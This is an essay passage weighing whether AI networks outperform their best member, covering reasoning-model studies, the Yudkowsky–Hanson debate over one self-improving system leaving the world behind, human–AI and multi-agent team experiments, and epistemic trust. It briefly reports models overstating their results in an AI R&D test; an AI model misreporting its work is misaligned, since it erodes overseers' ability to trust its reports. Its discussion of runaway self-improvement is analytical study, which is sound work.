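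The two forces are unlikely to balance at just this moment. But Holme's other point, that we should stop reasoning from analogies with human society, is harder to answer. Agents can already copy themselves mid-task and merge the results. No human society has worked like that, so we have little idea which lessons from history would carry over.

A single person or machine can also hold an ability that originally came from a society. Srinivasa Ramanujan learned much of his mathematics from a book by G. S. Carr that lists about 5,000 theorems, mostly without full proofs. He could not have started without Carr, but he then found a great many new results while working largely alone in India. Similarly, a model could depend entirely on human society for what it learns at first and still go on to surpass that society alone.

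### Models as social technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, start from the same dependence but reach a different view. They compare language models with libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what other people know, and they think the debate over whether models are intelligent agents is misconceived. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and Shalizi add, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), that someone with the right access to a model and its training data can trace an output back to individual texts and their authors.

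This view draws on an argument that the economist Friedrich Hayek made against central planning in 1945. Hayek pointed out that the knowledge an economy runs on never exists in one place. A shipper knows which vessels are about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which properties are briefly available. Much of this knowledge goes out of date before anyone could report it to a planner. Prices avoid this problem. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin without knowing about the mine.

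A price is a lossy summary that keeps enough information to act on and discards the rest for good. Farrell and colleagues think that models summarise written culture similarly. Such summaries can leave out something vital. Market prices may not reflect the harm done by carbon emissions unless a government taxes them. Before the 2008 crisis, central banks watched a few key variables while trouble built up in the housing market.

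The comparison is useful but loose. A price moves whenever people trade, and traders who misjudge it lose money. A model's weights do not adjust this way, and the people whose writing it learned from lose nothing when it makes a mistake. A model also cannot learn from text what nobody wrote down, which includes most of what Hayek's shipper knew. Hayek's argument is therefore a good reason to think that even a very capable AI system would need people or sensors in many places to report what is happening there. It is a weaker reason to expect many separate thinkers, because Hayek, who thought no planner could handle all the reports, had human planners in mind, and a single AI system might be able to.

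### Whether the models are agents

James Evans co-wrote both the 2025 article and the 2026 forecast, so the two positions cannot be wholly opposed. Both treat models as products of human exchange. But the forecast describes agents that copy themselves, assign the copies subtasks and debate with them. Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see models as self-motivated agents in the making.

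Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, argues more bluntly that a language model estimates which text tends to follow which and draws samples from that estimate. In his view, it has no beliefs, desires or intentions, and not even the kind of goal a thermostat has. Telling it to be an agent does not make it one, because it writes whatever would plausibly follow a passage describing an agent.

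This fits a bare model better than a model in a scaffold. A thermostat has a goal in the sense that it compares the temperature with a setting and acts to reduce the difference. An agent writing a proof in Lean can submit an attempt, read the error message and revise the proof until Lean accepts it. If the thermostat has a goal even though someone else supplied it, then this loop has one too, even if its goal was also supplied.

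In *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, Farrell (2026) uses such a loop, between a model and ordinary programs that report results, to explain agents, including those that write Lean proofs. But he denies that AI is becoming an individual intelligence. He borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun between intelligence, which belongs to one person and dies with them, and intellect, the knowledge and methods that a community hands down. Farrell thinks models capture intellect rather than intelligence.

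Farrell therefore disagrees with the forecasters about people as well as machines. The forecasters hold that human intelligence has always been collective. Farrell and colleagues think that markets and libraries transmit and organise what individuals discover, and would be pointless without individuals who perceive the world, revise their beliefs and set new goals. They also wrote in 2025 that AI systems were very far from having those abilities. That judgment now looks wrong for models that design experiments and revise their plans in light of the results, although people still set most of the goals.

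Training no longer consists only of imitating text, which is another difficulty for the library comparison and for the forecast's second premise. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success, whether or not a person would have done the same. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that it estimated a human player would choose about once in 10,000 times. The move came out of games the program had played against itself. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

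If a program and its copy count as a very small society, it is hard to think of a training method that would not be social. The example is limited, though, because the rules of Go decide who has won. Lean plays a similar role in mathematics. Where nothing so reliable exists, models still depend heavily on human examples and judgments.

### Debate inside one model

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, looked for signs of social interaction inside single models. Reasoning models have learned, through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in a long written chain of thought before answering. Kim and colleagues gave two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four ordinary models 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other areas. Another model counted four kinds of conversational behaviour in each chain: asking and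 answering questions, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them.

After controlling for length, DeepSeek-R1's chains of reasoning were about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than those of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. In the chain for one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five voices, including a sceptical one that kept rechecking the assumptions.

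These comparisons do not show that the conversation helps, so Kim and colleagues also ran experiments.

- **Steering.** They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable patterns, and picked one that occurs with words like "Oh!" in conversation. They strengthened it in a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1 while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. Suppressing the pattern lowered it to 23.8 per cent.
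- **Rewarding right answers.** They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle, with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. Accuracy climbed from near zero to about 58 per cent over 250 steps. Questions and conflicts of perspective became more common along the way, although nothing rewarded them directly.
- **Dialogue or monologue.** Before this training, they showed some models worked solutions in the form of a dialogue and others solutions to the same problems in a single voice. After 40 steps the Qwen models had reached about 38 per cent with dialogue and 28 per cent with monologue. In a second small model, Llama-3.2-3B, the gap after 150 steps was 40 to 18.

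Evans and colleagues conclude that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard tasks. The experiments support a narrower claim, because they all used small models, mostly on arithmetic puzzles. For the harder problems, Kim and colleagues rely on a statistical model of which behaviours accompany correct answers, and this cannot rule out that something else causes both.

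The definitions are also broad. "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives, so a single student checking her own sums would count as a society. Strengthening the "Oh!" pattern also made the model check its results nearly six more times per puzzle. Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and similar habits explain only part of the gain. They also found that strengthening a random conversational pattern helped about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random pattern of another kind. That is some evidence that conversation itself matters, but it is still hard to tell whether the model gains from simulating several people or just from self-correction.

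Even if the voices are real, they all come from one set of weights during one run, so they show a single member of a network working alone. If this bears on the performance claim at all, it counts against it, because one system now contains something that used to require a group. The voices also did not cooperate especially well. Reconciliation hardly increased during training, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that the approaches competed instead of combining.

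The result fits the dependence claim better, because the models had presumably learned how people argue from records of people arguing. A good test would be to repeat the training with a model that had never read a dialogue or a dispute, though enough text without either would be hard to collect.

Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the chains are a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. They add that the distinction may be unclear even in humans, since on some theories a mature mind develops by taking in the conversations around it. That may well explain why reasoning looks like conversation, but a person who has learned to argue with herself can do it alone.

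### One system ahead of the rest

If one system can contain a society's worth of argument, perhaps it could also improve itself without much help from society. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, defended this possibility in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. An AI that is good enough at AI research can improve its own design, Yudkowsky argued, and the better design makes it better at research. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. In the simplest version, each improvement leads on average to k further improvements of the same size, so that after n rounds the total is

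$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^n$$

If k is 0.5, the total never reaches 2, but if k is 1.1, it passes 100 after 25 rounds and keeps accelerating. When k is close to 1, a small change can therefore determine whether growth levels off or accelerates. Yudkowsky thought that one project might push k above 1 before the others and leave the rest of the world behind, perhaps within weeks.

Hanson replied that growth has nearly always come from many small innovations, which spread because their inventors sell them, share them or fail to keep them secret. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow far faster, yet no single farm or factory took it over. He expected AI systems to gain their power mostly from accumulated knowledge, much of it acquired from one another, and less from a few deep insights about design. Yudkowsky answered that no farmer or factory owner could redesign the human brain.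 If an AI system can redesign itself, the history of economic growth may be a poor guide to what happens next.

Events since 2008 partly support both views. Language models needed an immense amount of accumulated human knowledge, and several companies have stayed fairly close to one another, which is roughly what Hanson's view would predict. But Hanson had expected many specialised tools, and one general design has worked for translation, programming, mathematics and much else.

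Whether k could exceed 1 depends on how good AI is at AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training method as good as a newly published one that they had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the published method's gain, and the models' write-ups overstated their results.

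Owen and Bye acknowledge that AI can already do other parts of a researcher's job, such as writing software, creating datasets and tuning a system to score better on a fixed measure. But a researcher can excel at all of these and still fail to invent a new kind of method, and Yudkowsky's scenario probably needs new methods too. The 15 per cent is therefore evidence that the loop had not closed for the models tested, but progress is so fast that it is weak evidence about next summer's models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

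Even very able AI researchers might not push k above 1, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. He tentatively estimates that the feedback from better AI to better AI research is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. Naam thinks that adding more agents mostly speeds up work and does much less for the hardest problems. If he is right, this weakens both forecasts, since neither a single system nor a society of copies would take off without new breakthroughs.

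The two forecasts may also describe the same event. If a company ran a million copies of its best model on AI research and kept the results to itself, Evans and colleagues could call the copies a society, with a division of labour and disputes. Yudkowsky could call them the single system he was worried about, because they would have one owner and one purpose. According to Leodex's *DeepMind maps four pathways from AGI to superintelligence*, Google DeepMind researchers list self-improvement and collectives of agents among four routes to superintelligence that are not mutually exclusive.

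We therefore can't tell who was right in 2008 by counting the agents. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the gains would spread, which depends on how well the company keeps its secrets, how quickly its rivals can catch up, and how much of what it needs to know is still known only to others. The company's reliance on what the rest of humanity has learned would not slow it much, because it already has a copy of most of what we have written.

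## Whether networks outperform their best member

The performance claim is that a network can do what no member can do alone. A company relies on this claim when it runs a million copies of its best model in order to achieve more than one copy could. So does a hospital that gives its doctors a chatbot, or a manager who hands a problem to a committee. It is the easiest of the five claims to test, because researchers can give the network and its members the same task and compare the scores. However, the result depends a good deal on which scores they compare.

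### Which member to compare with

Suppose three people take a quiz separately and score 50, 60 and 85 per cent. They then take a similar quiz together and score 75. The group has beaten its average member, who scores 65, but it would have done better to let its strongest member answer everything. Beating the average is worth something if nobody knows beforehand who the strongest member is. The performance claim, however, needs a score above 85. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, define complementarity between two partners in the same way. Without their notation for the history of the interaction, the condition is

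$$r(A, B) > \max\{\,r(A),\; r(B)\,\}$$

where r measures how good the result is.

A stricter test also accounts for effort. Three people use three times as much working time as one, and perhaps the strongest member would have scored 90 with three times as long. Researchers rarely make this comparison with people, but it is much easier with AI because an engineer can give one agent a whole team's budget by letting it think for longer.

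### Groups of people

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as general intelligence, or g. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgments and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. One factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, and the next largest for 18 per cent. The researchers called the first factor c, for collective intelligence.

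Each group then played checkers against a computer. Its c score predicted how well it played, with a correlation of 0.52 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was only 0.18 for the average intelligence of its members and 0.13 for the intelligence of its most intelligent member. A second study of 152 groups, with an architectural design problem in place of checkers, gave similar results. Groups scored higher on c if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower if a few people did most of the talking.

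Riedl and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and concluded that how a group works together predicts this factor better than its members' individual skill does. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, analysed a similar amount of data and now favour a hierarchy with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning.

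Other psychologists doubt that c exists. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed data from six published samples and found that the general factor explained very little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected two statistical artefacts. If a few groups hardly try, they do badly on everything, which makes the tasks look related even without a general ability. Differences between group members could have a similar effect. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, reply that the critics misread the correlations and that the data support neither suspicion, though they agree that the measures need to improve.

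The replication record is more worrying. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples. Woolley and her collaborators reproduced the factor every time they tried, but every independent attempt failed at least in part. Across the studies that tested it, c correlated at 0.26 with performance on a later task, half the original figure for checkers, and about 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably. *High-performing teams* cites work by Bates and Gupta in which members' average IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups, which would leave little for c to explain.

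The design of the experiments may also explain part of the contrast between c and individual intelligence. When researchers assign people to groups of three at random, the groups differ much less in average intelligence than individuals do (the spread shrinks by a factor of about 1.7), so average intelligence predicts less of the difference in group performance. Three earlier meta-analyses that Rowe and colleagues cite put the correlation between average intelligence and group performance at 0.28, about the same as the correlation Rowe and colleagues report for c.

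Even if c is real, it does not support the performance claim. A weak correlation with the cleverest member's test score means that this score is a poor predictor of how the group will do, not that the group does better than that member would alone. The correlation would also be weak if groups regularly wasted their best member's talent, and there is good reason to think that many do. Chen and colleagues summarise research in which groups discuss mainly what everyone already knows and neglect what only one person knows. Members forget ideas while they wait to speak, and groups often agree before considering the alternatives. Teams avoid some of this when each member knows who knows what, for example when software developers know which colleague to ask about a piece of code.

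If c holds up, it would support a claim about the range of tasks a group can do well. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence requires success in many environments, and a group with a high c should do fairly well on tasks it has not yet tried.

### People working with AI

Experiments that combine people with AI come closer to the right comparison. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored roughly 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) above the person alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

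The average combines two opposite results. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding the person lowered the result by 0.54. In one of the experiments, Cabrera and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and classify bird pictures with help from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on both tasks.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
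|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. We can estimate how well people made that choice if we assume that they and the AI make mistakes independently and that people keep any answer on which the two agree. The person and the AI would then disagree on 48 per cent of the hotel reviews. To score 69 per cent overall, people would have had to pick the right side in about 60 per cent of these disagreements, whereas always following the AI would have been right in about 69 per cent. With the birds, people would have picked the right side about 86 per cent of the time, whereas always trusting themselves would have been right only 61 per cent of the time. So a person can be better than chance at judging when the AI is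 wrong and still score lower than the AI alone.

Nearly all these experiments used AI systems that are now old, mostly simple classifiers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature, read the papers and extract the numbers. Its October 2026 run covers 420 papers. People and AI together again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

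This is fairly strong evidence that the old result was not just due to weak AI. Its main limitation is that only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so the most important comparison depends on a small and possibly unusual part of the literature. Vaccaro and colleagues also included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models were well behind current ones. Newer models could change the result in either direction. The 2024 pattern suggests that the losses will persist or grow if people keep checking the decisions of an AI that is better than they are.

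Doctors working with AI can do much worse than the AI alone. Margondai and colleagues report that doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 74 for doctors without it and 92 for the model alone. People seem to follow AI too little when it is right, but they also seem to trust it too much when it is wrong. In another experiment, radiologists who normally judged about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly fell to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions.

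One promising way to do better is to divide the work. In almost all the earlier experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person made the final choice. The 2026 analysis finds better results, relative to the stronger partner, where the two handled different parts of the task. Another promising way is to let people learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and finds that explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also found out whether their answers had been right, and with losses when they did not. Both findings compare different experiments, so other differences between them could be responsible.

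The type of task probably matters as well. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the losses came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. For tasks such as writing or making images, the average gain was 0.19, but with so few cases it could have been chance. A meta-analysis of this kind can include only tasks that the person and the AI can each attempt alone, so it can't test the performance claim on tasks that neither could do without the other.

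### Teams of AI agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the stricter comparison. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of work, both as single agents and in small teams. The teams and the single agents had the same tools and instructions and roughly the same total budget, so an agent working alone got more rounds of reasoning. They organised the teams in four ways:

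- Independent agents worked separately, and a final step joined their results without comparing them.
- Centralised teams had a coordinator that handed out subtasks and combined the answers.
- Decentralised teams debated until they reached a consensus.
- Hybrid teams had a coordinator but could also exchange some messages directly.

The results varied enormously with the task. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

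| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents. Judging by records of what the agents did, the two extremes seem to differ because some tasks are easier to divide. A financial question often splits into parts, so one agent can read the news about a merger while another goes through company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. To make a wall in Minecraft, an agent has to look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the wall, in that order. A single agent did this in three turns, while a team gave one agent the recipe and another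 the inventory, which every agent could already see, and spent much of its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. If so, the case for teams should weaken as models improve. The table fits this rule only loosely, since teams gained a little on office tasks, where the single agent was well above the threshold, and hardly anything on command-line tasks, where it was below. Some of the effect is arithmetic, because an agent that already succeeds 57 per cent of the time cannot improve by 81 per cent without exceeding 100 per cent. But arithmetic does not explain why the teams did worse. The statistical model behind the threshold accounts for only about 37 per cent of the variation in results it was not fitted to, although it correctly predicts the best design for 87 per cent of new configurations.

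They also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures, which are easy to misread, measure the extra computation that coordination failures seemed to cause. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Later work has mostly weakened the case for teams. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested questions whose answers require combining several facts. When a single agent had the same thinking budget as a team, it matched or beat five kinds of team across three families of models, unless something interfered with its use of the material it was given. The paper concludes that many of the reported gains came from the teams' extra computation.

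Weak models do not necessarily gain the most from teamwork. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested teams made of copies of one model, and small models consistently failed to benefit from additional copies. Teams built from either of two larger models improved at first, but their accuracy in algebra and formal logic fell sharply as they grew beyond a certain size. Perhaps a model needs to be good enough to use another model's work but not so good that it doesn't need it. This is only a guess, because these studies used different tasks. None of them tested the strongest models of late 2026.

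The largest of Kim and colleagues' teams had four agents, far fewer than the thousand that reproduced the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours. Comparing teams with single agents on equal budgets also obscures the main advantage of a large team, which is speed. The thousand agents worked a total of 28,700 agent-hours, which would take one agent more than three years. A network can therefore meet a deadline that a single agent would miss, even if the single agent would eventually finish the same work.

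### What scaffolds and archives add

A model working alone can also improve if it gets a better scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system works out what to do in unfamiliar environments. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent in the standard setup and 100 per cent in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified both scores. The adapted setup can't solve anything without a model, so the combination clearly outperforms the setup alone. It is harder to say whether the combination outperforms the model alone, because the model needs some scaffold to take the test, and the standard setup is one too. The standard setup may also have held the model back, in which case the adapted one removed an obstacle rather than adding an ability. The model matters more than either setup, since the best models had scored under 1 per cent when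 the test came out in March.

For archives we have something closer to an explanation. Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, compares an agent that keeps its notes in a pile with one that keeps them in a library. Mainen calls the amount of text that fits in a model's window a page. Suppose that the agent needs one fact from an archive of N pages. Without an index, it has no way of knowing where to look, so on average it must read about half of them:

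$$\frac{N+1}{2}$$

With an index in which each page points to b others, every page it reads narrows the search by a factor of b, so it needs at most

$$\lceil \log_b N \rceil + 1$$

page reads. If N is a million and b is 100, the pile takes about 500,000 reads and the library 4.

The gap widens when an agent works for a long time and consults its own earlier notes. If it adds one page and looks one up at each step, searching the pile would take about 250,000 reads over 1,000 steps, while the library would need fewer than 3,000. Librarians and database designers have long relied on the same mathematics, but the theorem shows how much it matters for a model that forgets everything outside its context window.

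Mainen tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to find random codes in a store with ten entries to a page. With 500 entries, it typically read 21 pages without an index and one with a table of contents. When the table of contents was wrong, its accuracy fell to 58 per cent, against 94 per cent with no table, so it was relying on the table. Using only the fact that the pages were in order, the newer GPT-5.4 found the right one in about five reads by repeatedly halving the search, while GPT-4o-mini still needed 21. So a better model gains less from a well-organised archive, though the table of contents still cut GPT-5.4's reads from about five to one. That count excludes reading the table itself, which grows with the archive.

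GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with the archive dropped to 27 per cent when the archive held 200 encyclopedia facts instead of random codes and the index had two levels. In most trials the model used up its budget before finishing, usually without reading a single page of facts. Mainen's explanation is that the model treated the answers as already known and stopped following the procedure. But the same model answered every question about the same 200 entries correctly with a one-level index, so the failure apparently required both familiar content and a longer procedure. Mainen recommends having models build the indexes, which requires understanding, and having ordinary programs follow them.

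He also suggests that a model with an indexed archive is a different thinking system, not just a model with a tool. The theorem does not show this, because it is about how many pages a system must read, and that number is the same whether we regard the archive as part of the system's mind or as a tool.

### Dividing the credit for a joint result

If a network does better than any of its members, the Shapley value gives a precise measure of how much each member contributed. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. Suppose a person, a model and a checker (a program that tests answers) work on a set of problems, and we have measured how many each combination of them solves.

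| Who is working | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Person | 30% |
| Model | 40% |
| Checker | 0% |
| Person and model | 55% |
| Person and checker | 30% |
| Model and checker | 70% |
| All three | 85% |

The performance claim holds for these invented figures, since 85 is more than twice what the model achieves alone. Finding the shares involves having the members join one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how many points each adds.

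| Order of arrival | Person adds | Model adds | Checker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, model, checker | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Person, checker, model | 30 | 55 | 0 |
| Model, person, checker | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| Model, checker, person | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| Checker, person, model | 30 | 55 | 0 |
| Checker, model, person | 15 | 70 | 0 |
| Average | 22.5 | 47.5 | 15 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they always add up to the joint result, here 85. The checker's value is 15 points, although it solves nothing alone and adds nothing to the person's score. It raises the score only when the model is there to produce answers worth testing, so the 15 points don't measure intelligence in the checker itself.

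We can see this more clearly by breaking up the total differently. The person alone contributes 30 points and the model alone contributes 40, but 15 of these points overlap because both can solve some of the same problems. The model and the checker together add 30 points that neither has without the other, so the total is 30 + 40 − 15 + 30 = 85. Shapley's method splits those 30 points equally because it treats the model and the checker symmetrically, so the equal split doesn't show that the checker did half the work.

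The shares also change with the list of members. Without the model, the checker's share falls from 15 points to 0, although the checker itself has not changed. If all three members need electricity to work, and we count the power supply as a fourth member, the same method gives the largest share, 40 points, to the power supply, which nobody would call intelligent. The model gets 25, and the person and the checker get 10 each.

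Shapley values are still useful for deciding how to divide a payment, or which part of a network to improve first. They measure how much the result depends on each member, averaged over a chosen set of alternatives. A table of success rates doesn't show what each member was doing, which we would need to know to say where the thinking happened.

### Ten thousand copies of one model

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the computer-checked proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

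If every agent worked the whole time, they put in 880,000 agent-hours, about a century of work for one agent. A single agent might have needed less time because it could have learned from each failure before its next attempt, whereas many of the 10,000 may have repeated each other's work or followed ideas that others had already found hopeless. But even if 99 per cent of the effort was redundant, one agent would have needed a year, so the team could do what no member could do alone by any reasonable deadline.

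One could object that a team whose agents are all copies of the same model has only one member, since the copies have the same weights and would tend to do the same thing in the same situation. On this view, comparing the team with its best member is like comparing a person who works for a hundred hours with the same person who works for one hour.

Although the copies had the same weights, each had its own window of text and could learn what another had found only through a message or a shared file. They could still surprise each other, a little like two people with the same education but different experiences that day. The early Fermat teams broke down because of this separation, which would not have been a problem for a system that shared all its knowledge. Kim and colleagues use the same distinction to define agents. They count a system as a single agent if all its reasoning passes through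 one loop, however many tools it uses and however often it reviews its own work, and as several agents if separate loops have to communicate.

It makes sense to call the 10,000 agents a network when explaining what they achieved, because their organisation affects the result. They are much closer to one system when we are deciding how far to trust their agreement, since copies tend to make the same mistakes. Whether it makes sense to call them a network could also change with the technology, because nobody would need to organise the agents if one model could hold everything they wrote in a single context window and work through it at the same speed.

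The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the network that solved the problem included at least two people whom OpenAI did not count, and the agents may have been more impressive at carrying out a method than at finding one.

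A Shapley calculation could not resolve this, because it would require the success rates of the same 10,000 agents without the idea and of the two mathematicians without the agents, and nobody has measured either. The closest evidence of what the mathematicians could do without the agents came on 20 November, when Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported that month. But they had relied heavily on AI, and OpenAI's proof had already been public for ten weeks.

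## How trust passes from one member to the next

Dividing work among ten thousand agents saves time only if most of them accept what the others have found without redoing the work. The same is true of people in a laboratory or a hospital, who seldom have anything like the proof checker Lean to check their colleagues' results. But anyone who uses another member's result also takes on any mistakes in it.

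### Believing what one cannot check

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that even experts have to pay this price. His argument goes roughly like this.

1. We all believe far more than we could find the evidence for ourselves. Much of that evidence takes years of training to collect, or even to understand.
2. We can still have good reasons to think that someone else has the evidence. A patient may know that a cardiologist trained for years and studied the test results.
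3. These are also good reasons to believe what the cardiologist says, although they are not evidence about the patient's heart.
4. A patient who overrules the cardiologist replaces a better-informed judgment with a worse one, so it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.
5. Experts are in the patient's position for much of their own field, because they cannot repeat all the work that their results depend on.
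6. So either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or there are things that a community knows and none of its members do.

In support of the fifth premise, Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors on how readily high-energy light produces charmed particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then analysed the data, and one of them spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of it. Hardwig writes that many authors of such a paper do not know how the team arrived at a given number in it. Teams have grown since then. Scientific American's *Our Trust in Science Is Complicated* mentions a paper on the mass of the Higgs boson with 5,154 authors, whose names and affiliations fill 24 of its 33 pages.

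The third premise is odd, but Hardwig defends it by arguing that the case for a claim gets no stronger when a layperson learns that an expert has evidence for it. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this and argues that beliefs based on testimony do have evidence. Both sides seem partly right. The patient adds no new evidence about the heart, but the diagnosis should make the patient more confident, as we normally expect evidence to do.

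Hardwig leaves readers to choose between the two conclusions. Giere would have to choose the first, because he thought that only people know things, while anyone who says that the network knows the Fermat proof has chosen the second.

A common reply is that blind belief is not knowledge, but laypeople rarely trust experts blindly. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) notes that Hardwig later called this kind of trust blind, or at least partly blind, which suggests that laypeople have no justification for it. However, according to Miller and Freiman's *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, Goldman and other critics point out that we often hear the same report from several people, know something about their honesty and competence, and have seen whether experts' predictions come true.

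Miller defends Hardwig by comparing two scientists who each believe a different colleague's report of a discovery, with exactly the same evidence that the colleague is trustworthy. One colleague has good evidence for the discovery and the other has defective evidence, so only the first scientist gains knowledge. Miller concludes that someone else holds part of what justifies the first scientist's belief. But two people reading clocks can also have the same evidence when only one gains knowledge. One reads a working clock and learns the time, while the other reads a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and is right only by chance. So we can accept that knowledge depends on the state of its source without concluding that the community is what knows.

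### Trust and reliance

We rely on a source when we act as if its output were correct, and we can rely on a map or even a rival. When we trust a source, we also believe that it is competent and acting in good faith. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished the two by noting that we feel betrayed when someone we trusted fails us, but only disappointed when something we merely relied on does.

Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, argues that scientists need to rely on one another but do not need to trust one another. He defines trust a little differently, as assuming that the other person will succeed. Relying on someone means assuming only that the person can succeed and is trying to. Ty Cobb, one of the best batters in baseball history, got a hit in only about 37 per cent of his attempts. His manager could not assume that he would get a hit, but had good reason to put him in the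 team. Similarly, a lost hiker may follow a stranger's uncertain directions and still ask the next person.

Machery quotes a senior scientist who stopped reviewing a junior colleague's original data after some exciting early results, and later discovered that the colleague had made the data up. His advice is to keep working with others but to look for real signs of their competence and intentions. This is sensible but takes time. The hiker can ask again because there are few turns, but a physicist who suspended judgment about every result she used would soon have more to check than anyone can manage, which is Hardwig's first premise.

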